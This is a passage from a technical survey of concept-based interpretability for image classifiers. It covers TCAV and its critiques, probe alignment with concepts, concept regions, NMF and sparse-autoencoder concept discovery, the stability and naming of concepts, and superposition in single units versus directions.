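Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute that advice in *α-TCAV*. They fit one CAV to all the images and replace each yes-or-no count with a number between 0 and 1. In the version they consider best founded, this number is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If each sensitivity in the zebra example has a standard error of 0.2, the four photographs count as 0.99, 0.84, 0.31 and 0.93, with an average of 0.77. If a different set of random images then changes the third sensitivity from −0.1 to 0.1, the ordinary score rises from 0.75 to 1, while the smoothed score rises only from 0.77 to 0.86. Smoothing makes the result easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the name of the direction more accurate.

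### Captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they knew roughly what each one used. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with printed captions, using a different rate of wrong captions for each network. Accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every rate of caption error, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Fifty people who saw heatmaps for some of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

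The concepts in that experiment were easy to isolate because the experimenters could scramble everything except the caption. Concepts were harder to isolate in a medical experiment, where a network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). The concepts were signs that doctors use to assign grades. For grade 4, the relevant signs had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, a category of aneurysms more common at grade 2 had a relatively high score. The network often graded mild cases as 2, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell it to give those aneurysms less weight.

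Her reading fits the network's errors, but it assumes that the CAV represents that sign alone. Microaneurysms, which doctors do associate with grade 1, also had a high score. A CAV fitted to one sign could partly track the other, and then both would score high even if the network relied only on microaneurysms.

Kim and colleagues saw related concepts overlap in this way. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. They also proposed relative CAVs, which are trained to distinguish a concept from close alternatives instead of random images. For "striped", the alternatives could be dots and meshes, so the probe can't succeed merely by detecting a texture. In a later study of skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of images without the concept can substantially change what a CAV means, and that overlapping concepts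 made some of the TCAV results impossible to interpret.

### Concepts that no straight boundary separates

A linear probe can also miss a concept that the layer represents well. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the activations for tigers, zebras, lions and cows form clusters at the four corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. The network can tell the four animals apart because a straight line can separate any one cluster from the other three. But no straight line puts both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other, so "striped" has no good CAV.

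Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region instead of a direction. Their classifier uses a kernel, a measure of how close two points are, to label a new input by its closeness to known examples. This lets it draw a curved or divided boundary. Trained on 200 examples with each concept and 200 without, it was more accurate than a linear probe on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, most clearly in the networks' later layers.

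A region has no single direction to differentiate along, so the TCAR score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. Its correlation with the share of the class's images that people had marked as showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The corresponding correlations for TCAV were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

The comparison shows that the regions detect concepts well, but not that TCAR explains the classifier's decisions better than TCAV does. This is because TCAR and the human labels both measure how often a concept is present in a class, while TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score. A network might represent wing colour perfectly but not use it to classify the bird. TCAR would then be high, and TCAV would correctly be close to 0.5.

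### Probes trained without the concept

Researchers have often judged a CAV by how accurately its probe classifies new images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed that this accuracy is a poor measure of concept alignment, which is how closely what a direction responds to matches the human category it is named after.

The experiment used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The concepts were 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset, including cars, dogs and buildings. Each appeared in at least 150 images and filled at least 1% of the image. For each concept, a probe was trained on a late layer with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not, then tested on 100 more of each. A second probe, trained afterwards, never received an image of the object.

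1. Train an ordinary probe for "horse".
2. Run it on further images without horses, and keep 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a new probe to separate these 50 false alarms from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which do contain horses.

Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false alarms averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two sets of directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 between each ordinary probe and its counterpart (1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles). For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

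A probe can score well without detecting the concept, because objects tend to appear in the same surroundings. Cars, for example, are usually on roads. Images without cars contain fewer roads, so a probe that detects roads classifies most of the test images correctly. Testing on new images doesn't expose the problem, because they come from the same collection as the training images and have the same regularities. The link between cars and roads is a spurious correlation, which means that the feature helps to predict the concept but is not part of it.

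This problem is worse because the layer has far more activations than there were training images. The probe separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, but with so many dimensions, many different boundaries can do that. Nothing in the training favours a boundary based on the object over one based on its surroundings.

The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates how much of an ordinary probe is spurious. Both probes used the same images without the object, and the second probe's false alarms were images that the first scored highly, so some similarity was inevitable. Some of the shared features may also partly belong to the concept. The false alarms for "dog" suggested that the probe responded to features of animals in general, which dogs have. The accuracy of 74% is the stronger result. A probe can reach it without any example of the concept, so an accuracy of 81% is not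 good evidence that a probe has found the concept.

To see what the probes had learned, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each direction. The images for the ordinary "car" direction showed vegetation and stretches of road as well as car parts. When they subtracted the direction's component along the false-alarm direction, the vegetation and road became much fainter. They also mapped which positions in a photograph contributed to the probe's output. For "building", the ordinary probe often relied on the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates that the photograph was taken outdoors. People rarely run such checks on a CAV they named themselves, although they have to examine a direction found without labels before they can name it.

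### Better probes and better measures

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first uses outlines of the object to train the probe to predict whether the object is present at each position in the layer's map, rather than give one answer for the whole image. A road next to a car no longer helps the probe detect the car, because the road lies outside the outline. They call the result a Segmentation-CAV, and its average with an ordinary CAV is a Mixed-CAV.

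The other remedy is to make the probe translation-invariant, so that the object's position no longer matters. An ordinary probe has a separate weight for each unit at each position, so its CAV can represent something like "stripes on the left", as Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated with artificial images. A translation-invariant probe sums each unit's activations over all positions, then gives the unit a single weight. It therefore has far fewer weights to fit and fewer chances to rely on accidental cues such as sky in a corner.

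To compare the results, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three kinds of measure:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the background of each test image has given way to a random one without the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's answer that come from inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output moves when a change to the image leaves the concept in place, such as mirroring it, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. It equals 1 minus the size of the cosine similarity between the CAV and the resulting change in activations.

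The table gives averages over five repeats, with 50 positive and 50 negative training images for each concept. The last column shows robustness to a new background.

| Direction | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% | 0.938 |
| Ordinary probe, translation-invariant | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% | 0.957 |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% | 0.908 |
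| Pattern-CAV, translation-invariant | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% | 0.913 |
| Segmentation-CAV | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% | 0.990 |
| Segmentation-CAV, translation-invariant | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% | 0.993 |
| Mixed-CAV | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% | 0.957 |
| Mixed-CAV, translation-invariant | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% | 0.968 |

On new backgrounds, the ordinary probe's lead over guessing shrinks from 33 percentage points to 5. Even the best direction reaches only 60.7% accuracy. Some of this loss may come from the network itself, which may recognise an object less well when it is pasted onto an unrelated scene.

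The Pattern-CAV has the lowest hard accuracy, although Pahde and colleagues found it closer to the true direction. The two results are compatible because the images in each pair of the timestamp experiment differed only in the artefact. Photographs with and without cars differ in many ways, and a difference in means includes all of them. Between 10 and 250 training images per side, ordinary and segmentation-trained probes kept improving, while the Pattern-CAV was good with few images and then levelled off.

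The segmentation scores are useful mainly for ranking the methods. Training with outlines improves the score, but the Segmentation-CAV was trained on almost exactly what the score measures. A low score doesn't always mean the method failed, because each position in a late layer receives information from a large part of the photograph, so a contribution at a position just outside the outline may still come from the object.

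The robustness scores are the least informative. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a direction picked at random would also score close to 1. A high score therefore doesn't show that a direction follows the concept, though a low one would be a warning.

Outlines take work to draw, and a concept such as "greyscale" has no location to outline. The Segmentation-CAV is also less accurate on ordinary photographs, and it tends to learn textures such as shiny metal where the ordinary probe learns more distinctive parts such as wheels. For objects with outlines, the translation-invariant Mixed-CAV seems a sensible compromise, because it matches the best ordinary accuracy in the table and has higher hard accuracy than any direction trained without outlines.

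### Dogs, layers and unused artefacts

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores are still meaningful when the probes they are based on learn so much about an object's surroundings. They chose the concept "dog" because more than a hundred of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and computed a TCAV score for every class using images that contained dogs. Moving along the "dog" direction raised the class probability about 70% of the time for the breeds and close to 50% of the time for most other classes. All the types of CAV showed this pattern, but the translation-invariant ones agreed more closely with each other and had smaller false peaks for related classes such as primates.

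The 70% figure for dog breeds may look low because the probabilities of all the classes must add up to 1, so a move towards "dog" may raise one breed's probability while lowering another's. The contrast with the other classes matters more, because a direction that represented only lawns and living rooms should not have raised the probabilities of dog breeds so consistently.

Most layers gave similar scores, but in several late ones the peak for dog breeds disappeared, and more training images helped only slightly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment, since earlier research had found that concepts become easier to separate in later layers. The common practice of choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate could therefore select one where the CAV is poor. *E-TCAV* (2026) also reports conflicting results across layers on whether a concept is present. Nicolson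 and colleagues showed that directions in two layers generally can't have the same effect on the network for every input, and recommend testing several layers.

A probe can also find a concept that the classifier doesn't use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a VGG-16 on photographs of skin lesions, none of which showed the edge of a microscope lens. They then probed the network for this artefact with sets of images in which it accompanied melanoma more and more often, up to a correlation of 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on the artefact, yet the linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it. An even split across the 18 artefacts and diagnoses covered would give each 5.6%. Two types of CAV also gave the artefact high scores.

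As with cars and roads, when the artefact nearly always appears with melanoma, a direction for the artefact is partly a direction for melanoma, which the network certainly uses. Rane and colleagues consider all the concepts and diagnoses together and divide the variation in a layer's activations among them. When two concepts could account for the same variation, it goes to the one that contributes more. Their method found the artefact in the early layers, as expected for something visible in the photographs, but attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to it. They found that the network filtered the artefact out before the output. Assigning shared variation to the larger contributor prevents false alarms, but it might also hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

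Given this criticism, a significant TCAV score is evidence that the class responds to something that distinguishes the user's two sets of images, which is a narrower claim than "the classifier relies on stripes". Calling that something "striped" is justified only to the extent that the two sets match in every other respect, which is easier to arrange for a printed caption or a texture than for a car. The scores are also more convincing when they separate classes that should depend on the concept from classes that should not, as they did for dogs. Low probe accuracy is in one way more informative than high accuracy, because if a probe with enough training images can't separate the two sets, no weighted sum of the layer's activations tracks the concept well, though a curved boundary might still separate them.

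## How are concepts found without a list drawn up in advance?

A concept activation vector can only test for a concept that somebody has thought of. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) looked for the patterns behind a ResNet50's "chain saw" predictions without specifying any concepts in advance. The patterns seemed to include the saw's engine and blade, but also human heads, vegetation, tree trunks and jeans, a concept few people would have thought to test for.

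Methods that find concepts without a predefined list first look for patterns that recur in a layer's activations, without using concept labels. A person or another model then names each pattern.

### Activations as sums of patterns

To find the patterns, most of these methods put the activations in a table A, with one row for each image (or piece of an image) and one column for each unit. They then approximate the table by a product of two smaller ones:

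A ≈ ZDᵀ, where every number in Z and D is zero or more

Each column of D is a direction, and together the directions form a dictionary. Each row of Z lists the coefficients for one image, which are the amounts of each direction it contains. An algorithm adjusts Z and D to make the squared differences between A and ZDᵀ as small as it can, where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. When Z and D can't contain negative numbers, this is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

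Suppose a layer has three units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). An image with activations (2, 3, 1) is then twice the first direction plus once the second:

2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 1)

Its row in Z is (2, 1). Because the coefficients can't be negative, patterns can only add together, as the parts of an object do. The activations must not be negative either, as is the case in layers that set negative totals to zero.

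According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most methods that find concepts without labels are factorisations of this kind and differ only in their constraints. In practice they also differ in how they cut up the images.

### From image segments to subspaces

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides images of one class into segments of similar pixels, at several sizes. It pads each segment with a fixed colour, enlarges it to the size the network expects, and records the network's activations. It then groups the segments by their activations using k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest of a set number of centres. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and TCAV measures its importance.

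In the notation above, clustering gives each row of Z exactly one 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the two directions in the example were cluster centres, clustering would assign the image to (1, 1, 0), which is slightly nearer, and the explanation would omit the other pattern. The padding and stretching also create inputs unlike the training photographs. Fel and Picard's team were also concerned about how much information ACE loses when it discards clusters that look like outliers.

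ICE, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, replaced clustering with NMF, so that one piece of an image could contain several concepts. Later papers disagree about what those pieces are. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* describes ICE as factorising the network's own feature maps, whereas *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* says that ICE segments the images as ACE does.

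CRAFT also uses NMF. It applies it to square crops, which need to be enlarged but not padded. It selects images by predicted class rather than true class, so that the network's mistakes are included. In a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 had classified as "shovel", CRAFT found a pattern that looked like dirt and another that looked like the ski trousers of people clearing snow.

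CRAFT's other change is that it can factorise more than one layer. In late layers, the activations of images from the same class grow more alike, so several concepts can merge into one pattern. When a pattern is hard to understand, CRAFT collects the images that contain it and repeats the factorisation on an earlier layer, where the pattern may separate into simpler ones.

A square crop can still cut through an object, so Bianchi and colleagues crop around the regions where groups of units are most active. They also point out that NMF finds all its directions jointly, so asking for one more concept can change every concept already found. ICE and CRAFT leave the number of concepts to the user. Bianchi and colleagues try a range of numbers and keep the one whose concepts have the most similar image patches.

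All these methods represent a concept by a single direction, but a wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen from the front might produce rather different activations. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, represents a concept by a subspace, such as the plane of two directions and all their mixtures. It groups activations that lie near a common subspace, then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which each group varies most. Whatever lies outside all the subspaces goes into a remainder.

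The network's last step is a weighted sum, so each class score divides exactly into one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. These contributions add up to the score whatever the concepts are, so the useful figure is the size of the remainder. Grobrügge and colleagues call the part that the concepts cover "completeness", and it is 0.66 in their illustrated example.

They designed their own version, HU-MCD, to make the concepts easier to recognise, and tested whether it did in a user study. It outlines objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. It then passes each segment's outline through the classifier and discards activations that depend only on what lies outside the outline, rather than padding the segment with a colour. The first layer is an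 exception, because strict masking there could erase the shape of a small part such as a tyre.

### Sparse autoencoders

NMF usually runs on one class at a time and finds perhaps 25 concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands from a whole image collection. It is a small network with two steps, an encoder E and a dictionary D. For activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

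where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset. The list z holds the coefficients, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active coefficient, so most of them stay at zero, and λ controls how strong the penalty is. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that later designs mainly change this second term. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the K largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero.

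Unlike an NMF dictionary, an SAE dictionary may contain negative numbers and usually has more directions than the layer has units. The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients for a new image in one pass, whereas NMF has to search for them. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 2,000 directions for DINOv2, an image network trained without class labels. A TopK SAE reproduced 89.5% of the variation in the activations, against 67.4% for semi-NMF, a relative of NMF that allows negative numbers in the dictionary.

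Sparsity does not always favour the concepts a person would choose. SAEs normally keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the sparsity penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. At that length, rebuilding (2, 3, 1) from the two directions in the example requires coefficients of about 2.83 and 1.41, which total 4.24. A single direction pointing at (2, 3, 1) needs a coefficient of only 3.74. If the two patterns nearly always occur in that proportion, merging them into one direction lowers the penalty.

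Klotz and colleagues list this merging of concepts that occur together as one of three known failures. The others are splitting, where one concept is spread over several SAE elements, and absorption, where an element for a general concept does not activate in special cases that another element represents instead. Making the dictionary larger does not solve these problems. Moderate sizes worked best in SAEs trained on DINOv2 and CLIP. Larger dictionaries matched human labels better, but the matched elements responded less reliably when only the labelled attribute changed in a picture.

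Several researchers have applied SAEs to image classifiers. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained them on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Both classifiers sorted photographs into ten very different classes. In the ResNet-18, one SAE element usually dominated each class, while weaker ones represented details such as the surface of a golf ball or parts of the club. A "tower" element responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected how well it recognised churches.

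Flovik used the last layer before the class scores, where the network has already separated the classes. An element that is active for churches may therefore only reflect the class "church". The tower element is more informative because no class is called "tower".

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trained an SAE on the final feature stage of an aircraft classifier built on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. Several of the SAE's elements corresponded to recognisable aircraft structures, but others were polysemantic, responding to more than one concept, so an SAE reduces the mixing of concepts without eliminating it. The method also located features only coarsely.

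### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

Suppose that (1, 1, 0) stands for wheels and (0, 1, 1) for windscreens. A second dictionary could keep (1, 1, 0) and replace the other direction with the sum of the two, (1, 2, 1), which looks more like "whole car". The image with activations (2, 3, 1) is then one of each:

1 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 2, 1) = (2, 3, 1)

Both dictionaries reproduce the image perfectly, as they do every image with at least as much "wheel" as "windscreen". An image with a windscreen and no wheels would rule out the second dictionary, which would need a coefficient of −1 to reproduce (0, 1, 1). The rule against negative numbers can therefore distinguish between the dictionaries only if the data include the patterns separately. Without that rule, any invertible mixing of the directions would reproduce the images equally well, as long as the coefficients changed to compensate.

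Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that the problem extends beyond factorisation. In one of their examples, the network's features take only two values, u and v, each half the time, and two explanations fit. In the first, there are two equally common concepts, one always producing u and the other always producing v. In the second, one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v in the third, while a rarer concept always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Yet v identifies the concept with certainty only under the first explanation. Under the second, either concept is equally likely to have produced it. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) likewise concludes that, without further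 conditions, the recovered concepts are not guaranteed to match the true ones.

One could require the concepts to preserve the classifier's predictions. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, point out that a small error in reconstructing the activations can greatly change the class probabilities if it lies along a direction that the last layer weights heavily. They took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.

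FACE therefore adds a term to the NMF objective:

½‖A − ZDᵀ‖² + λ × KL(h(A) ‖ h(ZDᵀ))

Here h is the rest of the network, up to the class probabilities, and λ now sets the weight of the new term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. In the "train" test, FACE kept the accuracy at 100%.

FACE improved on the other methods more for MobileNetV2, a smaller network, than for the ResNet-34. Over ten ImageNet classes, the divergence for the ResNet-34 was 0.220 with FACE, 0.240 with CRAFT and 0.359 with ICE. For MobileNetV2, it was 0.221, 0.400 and 0.469. FACE also did better on tests that remove or restore the most important concepts, but its reconstruction was less accurate than ICE's, with an error of 0.497 against 0.296 for the ResNet-34. A very large λ made the results worse on ImageNet.

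The new term does not remove the ambiguity in the car example, because it depends only on the product ZDᵀ. That product is the same for "wheel and windscreen" and "wheel and whole car", so the predictions are the same too. FACE improves the choice of what to reconstruct, but it does not help choose between different ways of dividing it into concepts. Bhusal and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that a network identifies rabbits mainly by fur on the body, whereas CRAFT had ranked the head first. To support that conclusion, they need a reason to prefer FACE's division into concepts, in addition to its more accurate predictions.

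### Training the same method twice

If many dictionaries fit equally well, two training runs may find different ones. Fel and Lubana's team trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. They paired the directions in two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs averaged 0.54 and semi-NMF averaged 0.93.

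As a first approximation, about half the SAE's concepts seem to recur in a second run, and the other half seem to be new. But the average similarity between runs could be the same if every direction had turned by nearly 60 degrees. If half the concepts recur, a user could keep those. If every direction turned, no concept would recur exactly, and the user would have to look at the images to see whether the names still applied.

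The proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging cluster centres instead of the full data makes this practical, and one version allows small departures from the averages. This relaxed version had a stability of 0.93 and reproduced 89.3% of the variation, so it seemed to combine the strengths of both approaches.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the stability instead to how the dictionaries were initialized. The archetypal dictionaries all started from the same cluster centres, so they were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the experiment with DINOv2 and measured the distance between the final dictionaries, where 0 means no difference.

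| Method | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal SAE | shared cluster centres | 0.243 |
| Ordinary SAE | shared cluster centres | 0.068 |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. When Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from random starts on a small language model, the runs converged toward each other more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. After the same amount of training, the distance between runs was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. The image experiment used only photographs of rabbits, and the language experiment used only one layer, so the ranking might differ elsewhere. But the original comparison can't show that the archetypal constraint makes independent runs agree.

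The similarity scores may also be too high because DINOv2's activations share a large common component. Pairs of its cluster centres had an average similarity of 0.30 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. The archetypal paper reports that its data were standardised, which would have removed the effect, but its public code does not standardise them.

The constraint may still be useful for other reasons. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object got its own dictionary direction. On ResNet50 activations, the archetypal SAE reached 96% accuracy and the TopK SAE 82%. The dictionaries had as many directions as there were kinds of object, but nobody knows that number for ordinary photographs.

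A user who wants to name a classifier's concepts is better off training several dictionaries from different random starts. A pattern that appears in only one dictionary may be real, but there is less reason to think it reflects the classifier rather than chance in that training run.

### A person looks at the images

Researchers usually name a pattern by looking at the crops or images with the highest coefficients. Human judgement is most visible at this step, but it has already influenced the result through the choice of images, layer and number of concepts. Filtering rules also affect the result. Bianchi and colleagues discard any concept whose image patches have an average similarity below 0.5, so a pattern whose examples look too varied can be discarded before anyone sees it, even if the classifier uses it.

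The main risk for the person naming a pattern is that it mixes two concepts. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, searched an Inception network for directions along which the activations varied and to which the predictions were sensitive. The top direction for "police van" responded to vehicle parts and also to dogs' paws. Someone shown only the vans would have given it a sensible but incomplete name. The researchers clustered the inputs that most strongly activated this direction, which separated it into one direction for the police logo and another for dog fur.

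Graziani and colleagues interpret the directions only in the last step, and acknowledge that some may not correspond to any human concept. A person asked to name such a direction will probably supply a name anyway. This risk is harder to judge with FACE, because its extra term changes the patterns and Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people could still understand them.

### A language model reads captions

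Thousands of SAE elements are too many to name by hand, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming for SAEs trained on image patches.

1. Divide each image into a grid and have a captioning model describe every cell.
2. For one SAE element, find the ten images that activate it most.
3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the active cells have in common. The answer is the element's name.
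4. Give a language model that name and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every cell.
5. Score the name by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The language model has no access to the images, so it can't name anything the captions leave out. If an element responds to a faint texture that the captions omit, the language model may instead name the object that usually has the texture. That name could still score well in step 5, because the same captioning model describes the test images. The size of the grid cells also affects the names, since a large cell may contain several things and a small one may show too little to describe.

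Chiaburu and colleagues found that this score did not correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error. An SAE that meets its training objective well may therefore still learn concepts that are hard to name.

### The names come first

Language-anchored decomposition, the method by Akash and colleagues, starts by naming the concepts. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for "cat". The phrases may not include the class name, and a filter removes near-duplicates. To locate each phrase in an image, the method draws a small red circle at one position after another, and CLIP scores how well each version fits the phrase. The scores for each phrase form a map.

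The factorisation is the same as before, except that the maps replace Z and stay fixed. The method learns only the dictionary D, which contains a direction in the classifier's activations for each phrase. This removes the ambiguity of the car example, because exactly one dictionary gives the best fit as long as no map is a weighted sum of the others. However, this uniqueness comes from CLIP and the list of phrases rather than from the classifier. A different list would give different directions, and, as with any fixed list, the method can't find concepts that the list leaves out.

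Akash and colleagues tested the effect of the maps by letting the method learn Z as well, as ordinary NMF does. The classifier still made the same predictions from the reconstructed activations, but the score for removing the most important concepts fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The maps therefore help find directions that matter to the classifier. The test does not check whether the names are correct, because a map for "whiskers" that followed the whole face could also improve the score.

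A concept's name can also fail to match what its map shows. For a new image, the method no longer uses CLIP's maps but calculates the coefficients from the classifier's activations and the learned directions. Akash and colleagues see this as an advantage, because phrases that the activations do not support receive little weight. But if the learned direction for "pointy ears" also responds to the fur around them, the "pointy ears" map will include the fur, and nothing at this stage prevents that. The maps they show look convincing, such as one for "drusen-like structures" that falls on the yellow deposits typical of a retinal disease. Still, someone has to compare the maps with the images to check that the names fit.

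## Do concepts sit in single units or in combinations of units?

Network Dissection labels units one at a time, while CAVs and dictionaries label directions, which may combine hundreds of units. Labeling single units is enough if each concept has its own unit. But if each concept is spread over many units, most single-unit labels will be incomplete or wrong, and it makes more sense to look for directions. Some concepts may not have a single direction either.

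### How three concepts can share two units

Many units are polysemantic, like the 31% that Mu and Andreas could not describe coherently. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units with these activations:

| Concept in the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| wheels | 1 | 0 |
| fur | 0 | 1 |
| lettering | 1 | 1 |

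Both units are polysemantic, because each responds to lettering and to something else. The next layer can still separate the three concepts by using weighted sums and setting negative totals to zero:

wheels = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)
fur = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)
lettering = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

For a photograph that contains only lettering, these give 0, 0 and 1, as they should. But a photograph with both wheels and fur also has activations of (1, 1), so the next layer detects lettering and misses the wheels and fur. This error, called interference, has little effect on the network's performance if wheels and fur rarely appear together.

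In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has units. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. With five features and two units, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. Networks without the final ReLU step never did this. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

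A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one of them, the layer has enough units for its concepts, but the concepts' directions do not line up with the units. For example, in a two-unit layer that allows negative activations, wheels could have the direction (1, 1) and fur (1, −1), so both units respond to both concepts. Rotating these directions by 45 degrees would give each concept its own unit, but no rotation could do that if the two units had to represent three concepts, as in superposition.

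### Rotating a layer at random

Earlier research had suggested that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on AlexNet, an older image network, which they had trained to classify scenes. They took the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5, and applied a random rotation to the activations. With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees would replace them with

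0.71a₁ − 0.71a₂ and 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂

After the full rotation, each new unit is a mixture of all 256 original units. Bau and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the new units, using the same rule for counting detectors, and counted how many different concepts had at least one detector. The fully rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the original layer, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

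The rotation does not remove any information. If the next layer first reverses it, the network gives the same answers, so two layers can be equally useful for classification even though the units in one are much harder to name. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, also reports that rotation significantly reduces interpretability in AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, another collection of scenes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that operations such as ReLU can make features more likely to line up with units during training, because these operations act on each unit separately.

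The experiment shows that units are much easier to name than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. If every concept in the layer were a combination of five particular units, a random rotation would scramble those combinations as thoroughly as it scrambles single units, and the number of detectors would probably still fall. Finding out whether units are the best choice requires comparing them with directions fitted to the activations.

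### Units against principal components

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared single units with combinations of units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For the combinations, they used principal components. The first component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible at right angles to the earlier ones.

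In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in the activations. Matching that with single units took 2,782 of the layer's 4,096, starting with the most variable. The components could not do worse than single units, because by construction no other 42 directions can capture more of the variation. But a gap this large means that the units rise and fall together so much that a few dozen directions can summarise thousands of them.

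Dey and colleagues also removed directions one after another, starting with the most variable, and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy more than removing units. Some of that difference is also to be expected, because each of the top components carries more of the variation than any single unit.

The user study compared components and single units more fairly. For each component or unit, the researchers chose points along its direction, from low to high, and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. The 22 participants saw these patches once in the correct order and once shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. They did better with components than with single units in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected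 layers.

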